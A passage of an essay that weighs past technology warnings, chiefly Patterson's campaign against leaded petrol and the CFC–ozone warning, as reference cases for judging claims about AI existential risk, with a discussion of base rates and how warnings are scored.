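# Past Warnings About Dangerous Technology and What They Imply for AI Risk

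## What counts as an outsider, a warning and a vindication

Public warnings about new technology have a mixed record. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, correctly warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1970 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, wrongly forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the following ten years. People now cite both warnings in arguments about AI risk, which here means the claim that advanced AI systems could kill most people or permanently take control from them.

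Sceptics cite the population bomb. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial, treats Ehrlich's figure and a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, as part of one long series of failed prophecies. People who take AI risk seriously cite the ozone layer and climate change, though not always for the same purpose. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, lists the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that phased out CFCs, among the precedents. The protocol is relevant to whether governments can act together once they believe a warning, but not to whether the warning about AI is true. *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen* (Toggweiler, 2026), a commentary on the Swiss news site Watson, relies more on the similarity between the warnings.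 It argues that researchers have warned of climate change for 75 years and that people must not make the same mistake with AI.

Each writer picks a story whose ending everyone knows and invites the reader to expect that ending again. Which comparison is apt?

### Reference classes and base rates

Forecasters would call this the problem of choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to help estimate its chances. The base rate is the share of those past cases that had a given outcome.

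Suppose a fire brigade answered 200 automatic alarms last year and found a fire at 10 of the addresses, a base rate of 5 per cent. Twenty of those alarms came from restaurants after closing time, and 6 of the 20 were real, a base rate of 30 per cent. Tonight an alarm goes off in a closed restaurant. Both rates are calculated correctly, but the crew would do better to use 30 per cent, because nobody is cooking at that hour and smoke is therefore more likely to mean a fire than it would be at noon. However, the narrower class has fewer cases, so each one affects the rate more. One fire less would have cut the 30 per cent to 25, but the 5 per cent only to 4.5. If the crew narrows the class to this one restaurant, whose only alarm last year was false, the base rate is zero, which is useless because it comes from a single case.

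An argument based only on the ozone layer, or only on the population bomb, generalizes from a single case. Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons have faced the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who in 2021 pointed to the "n=1 problem" and to possible biases in the historical record.

A longer list helps only if its compiler did not choose the cases by how they ended. All 14 case studies in the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 study from the European Environment Agency, were false negatives, meaning that someone had warned of a hazard and nobody took preventive action. The editors had invited industry to submit examples of false positives, but no suitable ones emerged. A reader who took a base rate from that volume would conclude that warnings are always right. Mueller's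 *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) lists warnings that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, that nuclear war was unavoidable, and that terrorism was an existential threat. None of these proved right, so a base rate taken from his list would be zero.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second EEA volume, Hansen and Tickner took 88 cases that earlier writers had cited as needless regulation and checked each against later science. Only four held up: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Because of how the cases were selected, the share that held up, under 5 per cent, measures how often complaints of over-regulation were right, not how often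 warnings are false. The claimed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism is a clear false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it is not among the four because no regulator acted on it.

*True Warnings and False Alarms*, by the sociologist Allan Mazur, uses a better sample of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had already listed regardless of how they turned out. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid. That is probably the closest thing to an unselected base rate, though it covers only health fears that reached the news.

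### Who is an outsider, and to what

From here on, "warning" means a public claim that a named technology or activity will or may cause serious harm. The claim must name its subject because later readers can check little about a more general fear. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how, after the First World War, nearly every commentator in the West feared that modern weapons would destroy civilisation, but most did not specify which weapon. A warning also differs from a warning sign, which is an event that raises concern about a technology and gives activists something to point to. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects such events, including the Chernobyl accident and the discovery of the ozone hole. In the ozone case, the warning came in 1974 and the warning sign, the discovery of the hole, in 1985.

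The establishment here means the institutions whose judgement on the question people treated as authoritative when the warning was made. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) attributes delays partly to opposition from "the corporate and scientific establishments of the day", but those two may not be the same. A company counts as part of the establishment here only where officials or scientists deferred to its experts.

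An outsider lacks at least one of three things: training in the field at issue, a post in the establishment, or agreement with its prevailing view. Everyday talk runs these together, so that "an outsider saw what the experts missed" can describe an amateur or a full professor in a minority. A person can easily be out in one sense and in by another:

- Training: Ehrlich had studied insects, not agriculture or economics, but he held a professorship at Stanford.
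- Post: Rachel Carson, who wrote *Silent Spring*, had some scientific training but, as the review of Mazur's book in Resources notes, did not work as a research scientist at any institution.
- Agreement: Rowland had the training and the university post, and he dissented from the general view that CFCs were harmless.

An insider either has both the training and the post, or builds the technology. By these definitions, Rowland was an insider by position and an outsider by opinion, so the word "outsider" is of little use unless the writer specifies the sense. Someone who helps build a technology and then resigns to warn about it is also a mixed case, because they still have the training but no longer hold the post.

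Each kind of outsider status affects credibility differently. A person without training is more likely to get the mechanism wrong. A person without a post has less equipment and fewer colleagues to catch mistakes, but does not risk offending an employer. Dissent from the prevailing opinion is weak evidence against a warning when that opinion rests on little research.

### Four outcomes

A warning is vindicated if widely accepted later evidence shows that the harm was real and had the cause the warning named. It is a false alarm if such evidence shows that the harm was absent or far smaller than claimed. It is averted if the harm did not occur, plausibly because people acted on the warning. Otherwise it is unresolved, because the evidence does not yet show whether the warning was right.

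Calling a warning a false alarm should require evidence as strong as calling it vindicated, and a lack of evidence for harm is not enough. Hansen and Tickner require at least "high confidence" that the activity was harmless, which means 67 to 95 per cent on the scale they borrow from the UN's climate panel. By that standard, they classed the claim that mobile phones cause brain tumours as "the jury is still out". Most reviews had found no hazard in the first ten years of use, but tumours can take longer than that to appear.

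Averted is the hardest of the four to establish, because the better the response, the less harm there is to see. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* notes that the disasters treaties prevent "never become news". Little went wrong with the world's computers on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree over whether repairs prevented failures or there was little to repair. The natural test is to look at countries or firms that ignored the warning. If they suffered the harm it predicted, the action elsewhere was worth something; if they fared as well as everyone else, the alarm was probably false. No such comparison exists where everybody acted, or where the harm would have fallen on the whole planet at once.

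A warning can also be vindicated in part and averted in part. CFCs did thin the ozone layer, as chemists had warned, so the chemists were vindicated. Governments averted the far greater loss that unchecked production would have caused by phasing out the chemicals.

### Why verdicts are hard to reach

Verdicts change over time, so each one needs a date. Mazur studied cases a generation old to allow for such changes. When he returned to the cases in Lawless's 1977 book, judgements on many of them had shifted. Even settled accounts can be corrected. Chu (2026), in *Scientists find ozone depletion began decades before discovery of ozone hole*, reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have traced the earliest ozone loss to carbon tetrachloride, a dry-cleaning and degreasing agent. CFCs are still held responsible for the later loss.

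A warning can also be right about the cause of a harm and wrong about its size. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from human sources turn to acid in the air. In the 1990s several American critics of regulation called it little or no threat to forests, crops, lakes or people. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forest ecosystems were not known to have suffered, but that acid deposition had damaged some highly sensitive ones, above all the high-altitude spruce and fir forests of the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner read this as a real risk that critics had wrongly called a scare. But the verdict on the warnings depends on whose claim one is judging, because on that evidence anyone who warned in the 1980s that acid rain was killing forests in general had overstated the case, while those who warned only about sensitive forests had not. Palladium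 reaches a similarly mixed verdict on the few interwar writers who did name a weapon and predicted the bombing of cities. It credits them with foreseeing the form of such attacks but faults them for greatly overestimating the strategic effect.

A more radical objection is that warnings shouldn't be called "true" or "false" at all. Opponents of a technology predictably rate its risks higher and its benefits lower than its supporters do, and experts with opposing politics can draw opposing conclusions from the same uncertain data. If both sides' views are social constructions, neither has a better claim to truth, and a later author who declares one of them right has simply taken a side.

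Mazur replies that, given time, scientists do reach consensus about a wide range of alleged hazards, finding some real and others unsupported. They now broadly agree that CFCs destroy ozone. They also agree that research does not support the claim that electromagnetic fields from power lines cause a noticeable increase in leukaemia.

Consensus alone is weak evidence that a warning was right, because establishments have agreed on errors before and money can shape what they agree on. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents in which regulated companies recruited reputable scientists to speak up for products linked to a possible hazard. The evidence is stronger when it went against what people wanted or expected to find. According to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the British Antarctic Survey team that found the ozone hole at first assumed that its instruments were broken, so it is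 hard to see how politics could have manufactured the result.

Part of the objection still holds. People must judge how much harm is "serious", how much smaller is "far smaller", and which controversies belong on the list, because no measurement can settle these questions. Consensus may also take 30 years to form, and governments must usually decide sooner.

### The case record

For its 2013 volume, the EEA gave every author the same seven questions so that readers could compare hazards. Similarly, each of the nine cases below ends with a short record of eight entries.

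| Entry | What it holds | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Name, training, post, agreement or dissent | Fixes the sense in which the person was an outsider, if any |
| Who opposed | People and institutions, and their standing | Distinguishes a united establishment from a divided one |
| Who stood to gain or lose | Money, position and reputation on both sides | Interest can bend the judgement of either party |
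| Mechanism claimed | The steps from the technology to the harm | Separates an error about cause from an error about size |
| Evidence at the time | What a careful reader could have known at that date | Guards against hindsight |
| Prediction | The harm, its size, its date and its probability, as stated | Fixes what later events can confirm or refute |
| Response | What governments, companies and scientists did, and when | Without it nobody can tell an averted harm from a false alarm |
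| Outcome | One of the four verdicts, with reasons | Allows a count across cases |

The entry on gains and losses covers both sides because warners also have interests, such as selling a frightening book. The manufacturers' interest is usually easier to document. In 1975 Du Pont, a leading seller of CFCs, set two conditions for ending production: agreement among scientists worldwide and action by regulators. Third Bit presumes that the company never expected them to be met. Another reason to record the response is that acting on a false alarm can do harm. The measures that the United States took against swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths.

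Judging people by the evidence available at the time is fair to both the warners and their opponents. In 1974, Molina and Rowland based their warning about the ozone layer on atmospheric chemistry, since the ozone hole had not yet been discovered. An official who hesitated then should not be judged the same way as one who hesitated in 1986, after the hole had been reported.

The prediction entry needs the most care. Mueller complains that today's alarmists have learned to hedge, so that someone who gives human extinction within a decade a 10 per cent chance can claim ten years later to have been 90 per cent right. He has a point, since a decade without extinction cannot refute a single forecast of that kind. It can still count against the forecaster if the steps that were supposed to lead to extinction were written down beforehand and also failed to appear. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When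 an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, similarly asks for a clearly defined event, the assumptions behind it, and the observations that would change the forecast.

A warning has to be judged by the warner's own wording. An Issues & Insights editorial opens by attributing to Coxon the flat statement that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade". It later quotes his post, which said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could". Anyone who scored the opening version in 2030 would be scoring a claim that Coxon had not quite made.

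## Lead in petrol: Clair Patterson against industry-funded toxicology

The wording of the first warnings about leaded petrol is easy to check because the United States Public Health Service published a record of them. Tetraethyl lead is a liquid additive that stops an engine from knocking, which happens when part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Researchers at General Motors discovered this effect in the early 1920s, and some American motorists could buy leaded petrol from February 1923. General Motors and its partners then set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it.

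Doctors already knew that lead was an industrial poison. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how a chemistry professor wrote to the Public Health Service in October 1922 to warn that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the manufacturer Du Pont whether anyone had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, who had led the General Motors research, replied that nobody had experimental data but that the average street would probably be free of lead. In October 1924, of the 49 workers who processed the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, five died and 35 fell seriously ill. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General brought manufacturers, trade unionists and doctors together in Washington.

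### The 1925 conference

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading American expert on lead poisoning, told the conference that it might be possible to control conditions inside a factory, but not across a whole country. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on exhaust gases, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. In a private letter he asked the authorities to reverse their usual rule and keep such a substance off the market until somebody had proved it harmless.

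Hamilton and Henderson both had the training and a university post, so only their opinions made them outsiders. Most public health officials wanted proof of harm before a ban, and the president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics offered none. Hamilton and Henderson could not supply it either. Nriagu (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from a Bureau of Mines study that they had sponsored. The contract for that study gave Ethyl a veto over publication.

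The conference asked for an independent committee, which examined 252 men in Ohio. It compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and with 61 factory workers heavily exposed to lead dust. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character", and urged Congress to pay for further research. Leaded petrol had been on sale for less than three years and the study included no children, so it could not have detected the slow poisoning that Henderson feared. Sales resumed that June, but the government never did the further research.

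### Kehoe's rule and Kehoe's laboratory

Ethyl paid for the later studies instead, and Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati, carried them out. General Motors had hired him in 1924 to investigate the hazards at its plants. At the conference he had promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the companies would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion.

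The value of the promise depended largely on who would look for the danger. According to Nriagu, the lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, adds that for about 50 years industry was virtually the only source of money for lead research, and that most of it went to Kehoe. Critics therefore had to prove harm in a field where their opponent controlled nearly all the data. If leaded petrol was dangerous, the public would bear the harm for as long as the proof took.

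Henderson's rule had a weakness too, since nobody can prove that a substance is completely harmless. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who also consulted for Ethyl, objected privately that the same reasoning would rule out petrol itself. The committee's proposal avoided both problems by allowing sales while independent researchers kept looking for harm.

The first of Kehoe's three scientific claims was that lead is a natural part of the human body. He had found it in Dayton factory workers who did not handle the additive, and when critics said that the whole factory was contaminated, he went to a Mexican village and found lead there too. Kehoe knew that the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, but argued that well-used dishes gave off very little lead. In a 1960 lecture, *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, he still called lead in human tissues "inevitable".

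His second claim was that the body copes with ordinary amounts of lead, because volunteers in his experiments excreted about as much as they took in. The third was that lead is harmful only above a threshold. He said he had never seen lead poisoning begin in anyone with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. The average American had about 25, which was safe on this view.

### From the age of the Earth to lead in the snow

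Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came to study lead through dating rocks. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so scientists can calculate a rock's age from its proportions of lead isotopes, forms of the element with different atomic weights. In 1956 Patterson used meteorites to date the Earth at 4.55 billion years old, a figure that is still accepted.

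Rock minerals often contain only millionths of a gram of lead, and Patterson kept finding far more than theory predicted. The excess came from his chemicals and surroundings, so he built a laboratory with filtered air, purified his water and reagents, and made his staff wear gowns and masks. This work also showed him that laboratories measuring lead in people had been contaminating their samples, so even a sample with almost no lead appeared to contain a fair amount.

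He and his colleagues next measured lead in the sea, which mixes lead from all the surrounding land. Patterson's late-1960s essay *Lead Pollution* reports that the young upper waters held about five times the natural level of lead, judging by the older water beneath. From sediments, he and his colleagues estimated that rivers had once carried 11,000 tons of dissolved lead a year into the northern oceans. The modern figure was about 430,000 tons.

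Such an increase might have come from coal smoke, smelters or paint as well as from cars, but a comparison of isotopes pointed to petrol. According to Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of Patterson's work, lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on an isolated Californian mountain had the same isotopic make-up, which differed from that of lead that settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times.

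Greenland's annual snow layers later provided a dated record of lead. At the start of the Industrial Revolution the snow already held 25 times the natural level, and over the next two centuries this rose to 150 times. From about 1940 it tripled again in two decades. Patterson's team completed this record after his 1965 paper, so it supports the paper's argument but was not the basis for it.

### The 1965 paper

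Patterson published "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man" in the *Archives of Environmental Health* in September 1965. He mainly argued that toxicologists used the word "normal" for both the typical level of lead in people today and the natural level in people before they began to mine and smelt it. The typical level might be far above the natural one, and it would not be safe just because everybody had it.

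He estimated how much lead a person absorbs each day in each condition:

| Source | Natural (micrograms a day) | Typical American (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |
| Tobacco, a pack and a half a day | none | 10 |

Patterson estimated that a non-smoker in a city absorbed lead at about 30 times the natural rate and had about 100 times the natural amount stored in the body.

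Patterson had to infer natural lead levels because he had no uncontaminated people to measure. He reasoned from barium, a metal chemically similar to calcium. Plants take up less barium than calcium from the soil, and animals filter out more of it from the plants they eat. If living things excluded lead in the same way, a mammal in an unpolluted world should have about 500,000 times as much calcium as lead, compared with 2,000 times as much in soil. He checked the result against other metals close to lead in the periodic table.

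Patterson estimated that human blood would naturally contain less than 1 microgram of lead per 100 grams, that the average American's contained 25, and that recognised poisoning began somewhere between 50 and 80. He concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", by which he meant a widespread impairment of the body's cells too mild for doctors to diagnose. The evidence for contamination was strong, but he had not examined any patients, and his claim that it was causing illness was still a conjecture.

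### The replies

The journal's editor had sent the manuscript to Kehoe for review. Kehoe recommended publishing it so that Patterson's faults would be on display, and called him "woefully ignorant" of the field. He accepted that modern people took in much more lead than primitive people had, but argued that this mattered only if the body could not handle it. Long experience with monitored workers, he said, had shown that those below the threshold did not fall ill. He also thought that Patterson had picked the chemical elements that suited his case.

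Patterson answered that the threshold rested on circular reasoning. Kehoe had defined lead poisoning as the severe illness seen in factories, and found no lead poisoning where that illness was absent. His records could not have shown a milder impairment. Patterson also pointed out that the volunteer experiments had not measured inhaled lead, although the lungs absorb a much larger share of lead than the gut does.

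Kehoe and Patterson often agreed on a measurement but compared it with different things. City air in the 1960s contained about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre. Kehoe's experiments had led him to put the safe level at around 100, so he saw a wide margin of safety. Patterson put the pre-industrial level at 0.0005 and saw a 2,000-fold increase. Neither comparison could show whether 1 microgram did any harm.

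In June 1966 a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie heard both Kehoe and Patterson. The Surgeon General had already told the senators that low levels of lead might be harming children and pregnant women. Kehoe testified that there was no evidence of a danger to public health, and that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war. When Muskie asked whether he was certain, Kehoe said he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive". A week later Patterson told the senators that the page of data Kehoe had used also included figures from another sampling network, which showed lead in Cincinnati's air rising. Needleman adds that Kehoe's laboratory had sampled more industrial sites in the early years than later, which may explain the decline Kehoe reported.

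The California health department went further than the senators. In 1965 it had joined the lead industry and the Public Health Service in a report that found no threat from leaded petrol. Patterson persuaded the state's governor to order a review, and in 1967 the department reversed its view based on the same data.

Patterson suffered professionally for his stand, although much of the evidence is his own testimony. In an essay from the late 1960s, he wrote that the American Petroleum Institute had cancelled its support for his research. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, he added that Ethyl representatives had tried to buy him out with research money, that he had lost a long-standing Public Health Service contract, and that some Caltech trustees had tried to get him dismissed. Needleman's account is that of an ally, since he admired Patterson and had his own disputes with the lead industry.

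Patterson's exclusion from official advice is better documented. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency paid the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to review airborne lead. The council left Patterson off the panel, along with other scientists who had published worrying results. Its consultants included two people from Kehoe's laboratory, three from Du Pont and one from Ethyl, and it assigned major parts of the draft to industry scientists. The panel found no conclusive evidence that airborne lead raised blood lead levels at concentrations below 2 micrograms per cubic metre, about the level in many cities. Patterson did serve on a later Academy committee, which reported in 1980, and he contributed a dissenting chapter.

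### What settled it

By then researchers had started to fill the two gaps in his argument, one of which was the natural level of lead in the body. In 1979 Patterson and two colleagues published measurements of lead in the bones and teeth of Peruvians who had died about 1,600 years earlier. Modern skeletons contained several hundred to a thousand times as much, so his 1965 estimate of a 100-fold increase had been too low.

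The other gap in the evidence was harm below Kehoe's threshold. Blood mainly shows recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so Herbert Needleman collected milk teeth shed by schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. In 1979 he compared the 58 children whose teeth had the most lead with the 100 whose teeth had the least, and the high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test. Teachers who did not know the lead levels had also rated the classroom behaviour of more than 2,000 children, and poor ratings became steadily more common as tooth lead rose.

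Researchers cannot randomly assign children to lead exposure, so poverty or parenting might explain some of the gap. Needleman had adjusted for several such factors. Critics, some with industry ties, attacked his selection of children and his statistics, and a hearing at his university in 1992 found errors but no misconduct. Later studies, which followed children from birth, also found deficits, at lower and lower levels of lead. PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead* notes that before Needleman's work, researchers had considered lead poisoning a short-term, easily treated problem.

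The fall in petrol lead was a national test of Kehoe's belief that most of the lead in people was natural. If he was right, changing the petrol should have made little difference. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol dropped by about half, and a government health survey recorded a 37 per cent fall in average blood lead, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. (A decilitre of blood weighs a little over 100 grams, so these figures are close to Kehoe's units.) By 1998, according to Needleman, the average for American children was 3.6, down from 15 in 1978, though part of the later decline came from food manufacturers using less lead solder in cans.

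### The phase-out

Patterson had not expected evidence to achieve much, and wrote in his essay that emotion, not knowledge, governed action on pollution. He put his hopes in Oregon wheat farmers, who wanted to sell alcohol as a substitute for the additive. The catalytic converter turned out to help a great deal. Car makers began fitting it to most new American cars in the 1975 model year to reduce other pollutants, and those cars needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins the converter. The health evidence then strengthened the case for removing lead from the remaining petrol.

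The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, although some small aircraft still use leaded fuel. A 2022 study estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children, mainly because of petrol, and had lost a total of 824 million IQ points. Global estimates cover lead from all sources, including paint, batteries and cookware, and they vary widely. The Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 900,000 deaths to lead in 2019. World Bank researchers, who counted more of the ways lead damages the heart and arteries, estimated 5.5 million for the same year.

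The warning has therefore been vindicated. The European Environment Agency, whose 2013 volume also examined alleged false alarms, counts leaded petrol among the "widely accepted tragedies". Patterson's boldest claim, that the average American was being harmed, has held up too. American health authorities now recommend follow-up for a child whose blood lead reaches 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, about a seventh of the 1965 average.

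| Entry | Lead in petrol |
|---|---|
| Who warned | Hamilton and Henderson in 1925, with relevant training and university posts, against majority opinion. Patterson from 1965, with a post at Caltech but no medical training, against the accepted view |
| Who opposed | The manufacturers and Kehoe throughout. Most public health officials in 1925, and many toxicologists in the 1960s |
| Who stood to gain or lose | General Motors, Du Pont, Standard Oil and Ethyl had sales at stake, and Kehoe his laboratory and reputation. Patterson lost research money |
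| Mechanism claimed | Exhaust spreads lead through air, dust and food, the body stores it, and it damages the nervous system at doses too low to cause obvious illness |
| Evidence at the time | In 1925, known poisonings in factories but no data on the public. In 1965, strong evidence of contamination and only indirect evidence of harm |
| Prediction | Henderson: slow poisoning that nobody would notice until use was nearly universal, with no date or number. Patterson: the average American was already being harmed |
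| Response | Brief suspension in 1925–26, then about 50 years of growing use. Phase-out from the 1970s, complete for road vehicles worldwide in 2021 |
| Outcome | Vindicated. The phase-out averted further harm |

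## CFCs and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer behind leaded petrol, also developed CFCs. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if a pipe leaked. In 1928 Midgley's team found a family of compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that were neither flammable nor toxic, and in 1930 he demonstrated this to chemists by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle. Du Pont sold the gases as Freon. By the early 1970s factories were making nearly a million tonnes a year, and most of it ended up in the air.

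Midgley had tested for the hazards people knew about. The one he missed arises more than 20 kilometres up.

### Who asked the question

James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs, was the first person to look for them in the open air. On a voyage to the Antarctic and back in 1971–72 he found CFC-11, a common spray-can gas, in every one of about 50 air samples. In his 1973 report he wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

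Sherwood Rowland heard about the measurements in 1972 and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. He had founded the chemistry department at the University of California, Irvine, and was known for studying the reactions of radioactive atoms. Mario Molina, who had just finished a doctorate on chemical lasers, joined him in the autumn of 1973 and chose to study that question from a list of possible projects.

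Other scientists had already shown that traces of a gas could damage the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric scientist, found in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone without being used up. A year later Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, warned that the exhaust of the planned supersonic airliners would do this on a large scale. When Molina and Rowland took their result to Johnston, he told them that Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone at the University of Michigan had recently worked out how chlorine also destroys ozone without being used up. Stolarski and Cicerone had been studying rocket exhaust, a far smaller source of chlorine than CFCs.

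Rowland was a scientific insider who held a dissenting view, and much the same is true of Molina, who was at the start of his career. Both were new to the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the ozone, and had to learn about its winds and light as they worked. Their dissent was mild, since no body of experts had studied CFCs and cleared them. Lovelock, who saw no hazard in CFCs, was further outside than either because he worked from home without a regular university post.

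### The chemistry of the 1974 paper

Most gases that escape into the air do not last. Rain washes out the soluble ones, sunlight breaks up others, and hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of the water molecule, destroys most of the rest. CFCs do not dissolve in water, do not react with hydroxyl, and do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere. Molina and Rowland could find only one thing that would destroy them. Over many years, air currents carry them above much of the ozone, where ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 nanometres splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

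- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with one of the single oxygen atoms that sunlight produces at that height. The two oxygen atoms form O₂, and the chlorine atom is freed to react with more ozone. The cycle also uses up that single oxygen atom, which would probably have formed new ozone.

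A chlorine atom keeps destroying ozone until it reacts with something else, usually methane, and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. Hydroxyl can free the chlorine again, so the destruction stops permanently only when the chlorine sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. By then, on the usual estimate, one atom has destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules. This is why a million tonnes of CFCs a year could threaten a layer that holds about three billion tonnes of ozone.

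Molina and Rowland published their paper in *Nature* in June 1974. They estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. A gas that lasts a century builds up until the air holds roughly a century's worth of emissions, so they expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times the 1974 level. That September they estimated that, if production stayed constant, the world would eventually lose between about 7 and 13 per cent of its ozone. The extra ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer. They called for an end to the release of CFCs.

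Patterson thought the harm he warned about was already under way, whereas Molina and Rowland forecast future harm from laboratory data and a simple model of the atmosphere.

### Ten years of changing forecasts

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the theory four times in eight years. Each committee estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs at about the current rate.

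| Report | Estimated eventual loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 per cent (range 2 to 20) | Chemists had added chlorine nitrate, a compound that ties up chlorine |
| 1979 | About 16 per cent (range 5 to 28) | A reaction that produces hydroxyl proved much faster than they had thought, and hydroxyl frees chlorine |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent | Reactions that remove hydroxyl also proved faster |
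| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent | Further corrections of the same kind |

The 1976 committee accepted the mechanism. By then, balloon flights had shown that CFC concentrations fell with height much as the theory predicted. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. But other uses, such as foam and solvents, kept growing, and by the early 1980s world production was rising again.

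In the late 1970s, the manufacturers made a reasonable case for delaying regulation. Ozone varies widely with season and latitude, and statisticians searching ground station records found no clear downward trend. CFCs had replaced dangerous refrigerants. According to the models, a few years' delay would add only a fraction of a per cent to the eventual ozone loss, whereas a ban would cost money at once. The 1976 committee partly agreed and advised regulators to wait for up to two years. Lovelock also urged caution about regulating. By 1984, the estimate of eventual loss had fallen to 2 to 4 per cent, and waiting seemed to have been the right decision.

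This case for delay was weak because it relied on the models to show that waiting would do little harm, while treating them as too uncertain to justify action. Du Pont offered to stop producing CFCs once scientists and regulators agreed, but it set no date. The European Environment Agency describes CFCs as one of the hazards that create "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences, because by the time anyone can measure the damage, decades more of it are on the way.

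Some critics also objected that sea spray and volcanoes release far more chlorine than CFCs do. They do, but mostly as salt or hydrogen chloride, and rain removes nearly all of it before it reaches the stratosphere. Satellite instruments later found hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere in amounts that matched the breakdown of CFCs and that natural sources could not explain.

### The hole that nobody predicted

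In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published readings from Halley Bay, where the survey had measured ozone since the 1950s. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure (NOAA, 2026). The October average at Halley had fallen from about 300 units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. A year before publication, the National Academy had expected a loss of 2 to 4 per cent.

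A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors, and NASA's scientists had not yet determined whether they were. When they did, they found that the loss covered all of Antarctica.

Chemists had predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, but nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, although AI Impacts says the hole "had been predicted". The models of the time could not have produced one because they included only reactions between gases. In those models, most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere was held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone, and CFCs did most of their damage near 40 kilometres, where single oxygen atoms are plentiful. The hole was at about 12 to 22 kilometres, in early spring, when the sun has barely returned and such atoms are scarce.

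Clouds were the missing piece. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps cold air over Antarctica, and the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, explains that polar stratospheric clouds form there in the extreme cold. In 1986 Susan Solomon of NOAA, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that the two chlorine compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles:

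- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

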